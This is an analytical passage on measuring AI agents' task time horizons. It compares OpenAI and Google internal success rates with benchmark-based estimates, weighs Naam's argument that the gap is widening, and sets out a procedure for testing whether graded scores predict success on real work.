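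Changes in which tasks researchers delegate may also explain part of the improvement, as OpenAI acknowledges. Suppose agents' success rates stay at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on coding tasks. If monitoring grows from 20% to 60% of their tasks, their overall success rate rises from 36% to 57% although they haven't improved at either. OpenAI's September report shows that the use of agents for technical help and monitoring had grown notably since January, and agents now do best at these kinds of work. But researchers may also have started delegating harder tasks of each kind, which would hide some of the agents' improvement.

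### Are benchmark horizons 33 to 41 times too long?

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam compares OpenAI's data and a similar chart from Google with horizons extrapolated from benchmarks. He puts the 80% horizon, the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time, at 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google. The benchmark-based horizons are about nine hours and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long.

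Agents do worse at real work. Newsroom America says OpenAI reported that its own models perform less well on tasks from employees than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite. How large the difference is, and whether it is growing, remains uncertain. A 33-fold gap is a delay of about 20 months if time horizons on real work double every four months, but eight years if they double every 19 months.

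Naam estimates his benchmark figures from the Epoch Capabilities Index rather than measuring them directly, using the rule that about five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. The longest 80% horizon he cites from METR's chart is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. That is 15 times the OpenAI figure and 27 times the Google figure, although it compares models from different companies. Extrapolation may therefore account for some of the gap.

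He also raises OpenAI's figure to allow for faulty tools and for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible. Such tasks can greatly lower the horizon at 80% success. A system with a 50% horizon of 64 minutes and a slope of 0.6 per doubling has an 80% horizon of 13 minutes. If 15% of its tasks are impossible, it has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, so its 80% horizon falls to less than three minutes, while its 50% horizon falls only to 42 minutes. If more than 20% are impossible, it has no 80% horizon.

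Naam is right to make this correction, but the result depends on how many failures he attributes to the tasks and tools. He says this uncertainty doesn't change his overall conclusions much. OpenAI's published rates support the rough size of his estimate. A curve through the October rates for the two groups of tasks, with each group placed at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, gives an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. The exact match with his estimate is partly luck, because the calculation extends the curve to tasks much shorter than those in either group.

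Much more of the gap may come from a difference in whose time is measured. METR times skilled newcomers, while OpenAI's estimates may reflect people who already know the company's code. On METR's own code, newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as insiders. If the same were true of OpenAI's code, a task that takes an insider 16 minutes would take a newcomer 1.3 to 4.8 hours, which is close to METR's longest measured 80% horizon. Google's nine minutes would become 45 minutes to 2.7 hours.

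Naam allows for a difference of up to ten times and points out that the gap is larger. Dividing the gap by ten leaves 3.3 times for OpenAI and 4.1 times for Google. Messier tasks could easily explain a gap of that size, but the tenfold correction is uncertain. It comes from one organisation's code and would be too large if the companies' estimates already assumed someone without inside knowledge.

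Naam's claim that the gap is widening has less support. Google published figures for only one period, so they can't show growth. For OpenAI, the same curve calculation gives different answers at the two success rates:

| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

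OpenAI's agents improved almost as fast as METR's trend would predict at 50% success, but much more slowly at 80%, as Naam says. The 80% result is sensitive to small changes in the data. If the October success rate on tasks of four to eight hours had been 33% instead of 35%, the doubling time at 80% would be less than eight months, while the result at 50% would hardly change.

Naam's comparison of growth covers June to October, when METR's trend would predict about one doubling of the time horizon. A doubling raises an 80% success rate by only six to eight percentage points, so a modest change in the tasks that researchers delegate could hide it. An increasing share of impossible tasks would explain slow growth, but a constant share would not, because it shortens every horizon by the same factor.

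The data are therefore good evidence that an agent's benchmark horizon greatly overstates the length of tasks it can reliably do at work, but they are too limited to show that this gap is growing.

### Checking a graded score against results at work

A success rate, even on real tasks, doesn't show how useful a system is. Suppose an agent succeeds at 46% of tasks that take a person three hours, saving an average of 83 minutes of work per task. If a person needs 15 minutes to check each result, the net saving is 68 minutes. If checking takes 90 minutes, using the agent wastes time. Graded tests leave out checking time because a program checks the results.

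One way to measure a system's value is to ask what users would give up to keep it. OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would trade for three more months of access to leading programming agents. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power and, to a separate question, 40% of its staff. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer working with a model from 2024. These answers suggest that agents can be valuable even when they fail more than half of the longer tasks. But the choices were hypothetical, and the respondents work for the company that makes the product.

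Measuring how much faster people work with AI is more direct but has become difficult. In its February 2026 progress report, METR explains that how much people expected AI to speed them up affected which work entered its study. Many developers also use several agents at once, so the time they spend on one task no longer shows how much they get done.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon," a measure that compares costs. It is the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent is cheaper below that budget, and the person is cheaper above it.

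METR tested six AI models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible. It estimated that people spend about 16 hours, or $2,500, on each 1% improvement, although this figure is very uncertain. Each AI model could spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%, while the apparent gains of two older models were noise. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The contest is more open-ended than most graded tasks because solvers must find their own ideas, but training time still determines the result.

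To find out whether a graded score predicts success at a particular workplace, an evaluator can make the prediction first and then test it:

1. Take a random sample of the tasks a team has to do, including those its members would normally keep for themselves.
2. Ask people who know the work to estimate each task's length in advance, and time some of the tasks to check the estimates.
3. Use the curve from the graded suite to predict the success rate for tasks of each length.
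4. Have reviewers judge the finished work without knowing whether a person or an AI system did it, and record how long they spend checking and correcting it.
5. Repeat the test with the next system, keeping the same mix of tasks.

A system with a graded horizon of eight hours and a slope of 0.6 should succeed at about 65% of four-hour tasks. If it succeeds at only 40% of real four-hour tasks, the graded score overstates how well it does real work. If its successor has a graded horizon of 16 hours, the prediction rises to 77%. A rise from 40% to about 55% on the real tasks would mean the improvement carried over in full, while a rise to 42% would mean almost none of it did. With 400 real tasks in each test, the margin of error for the change is about 7 percentage points, which is small enough to tell these outcomes apart. With 50 tasks, it is about 19 points, which is too large.
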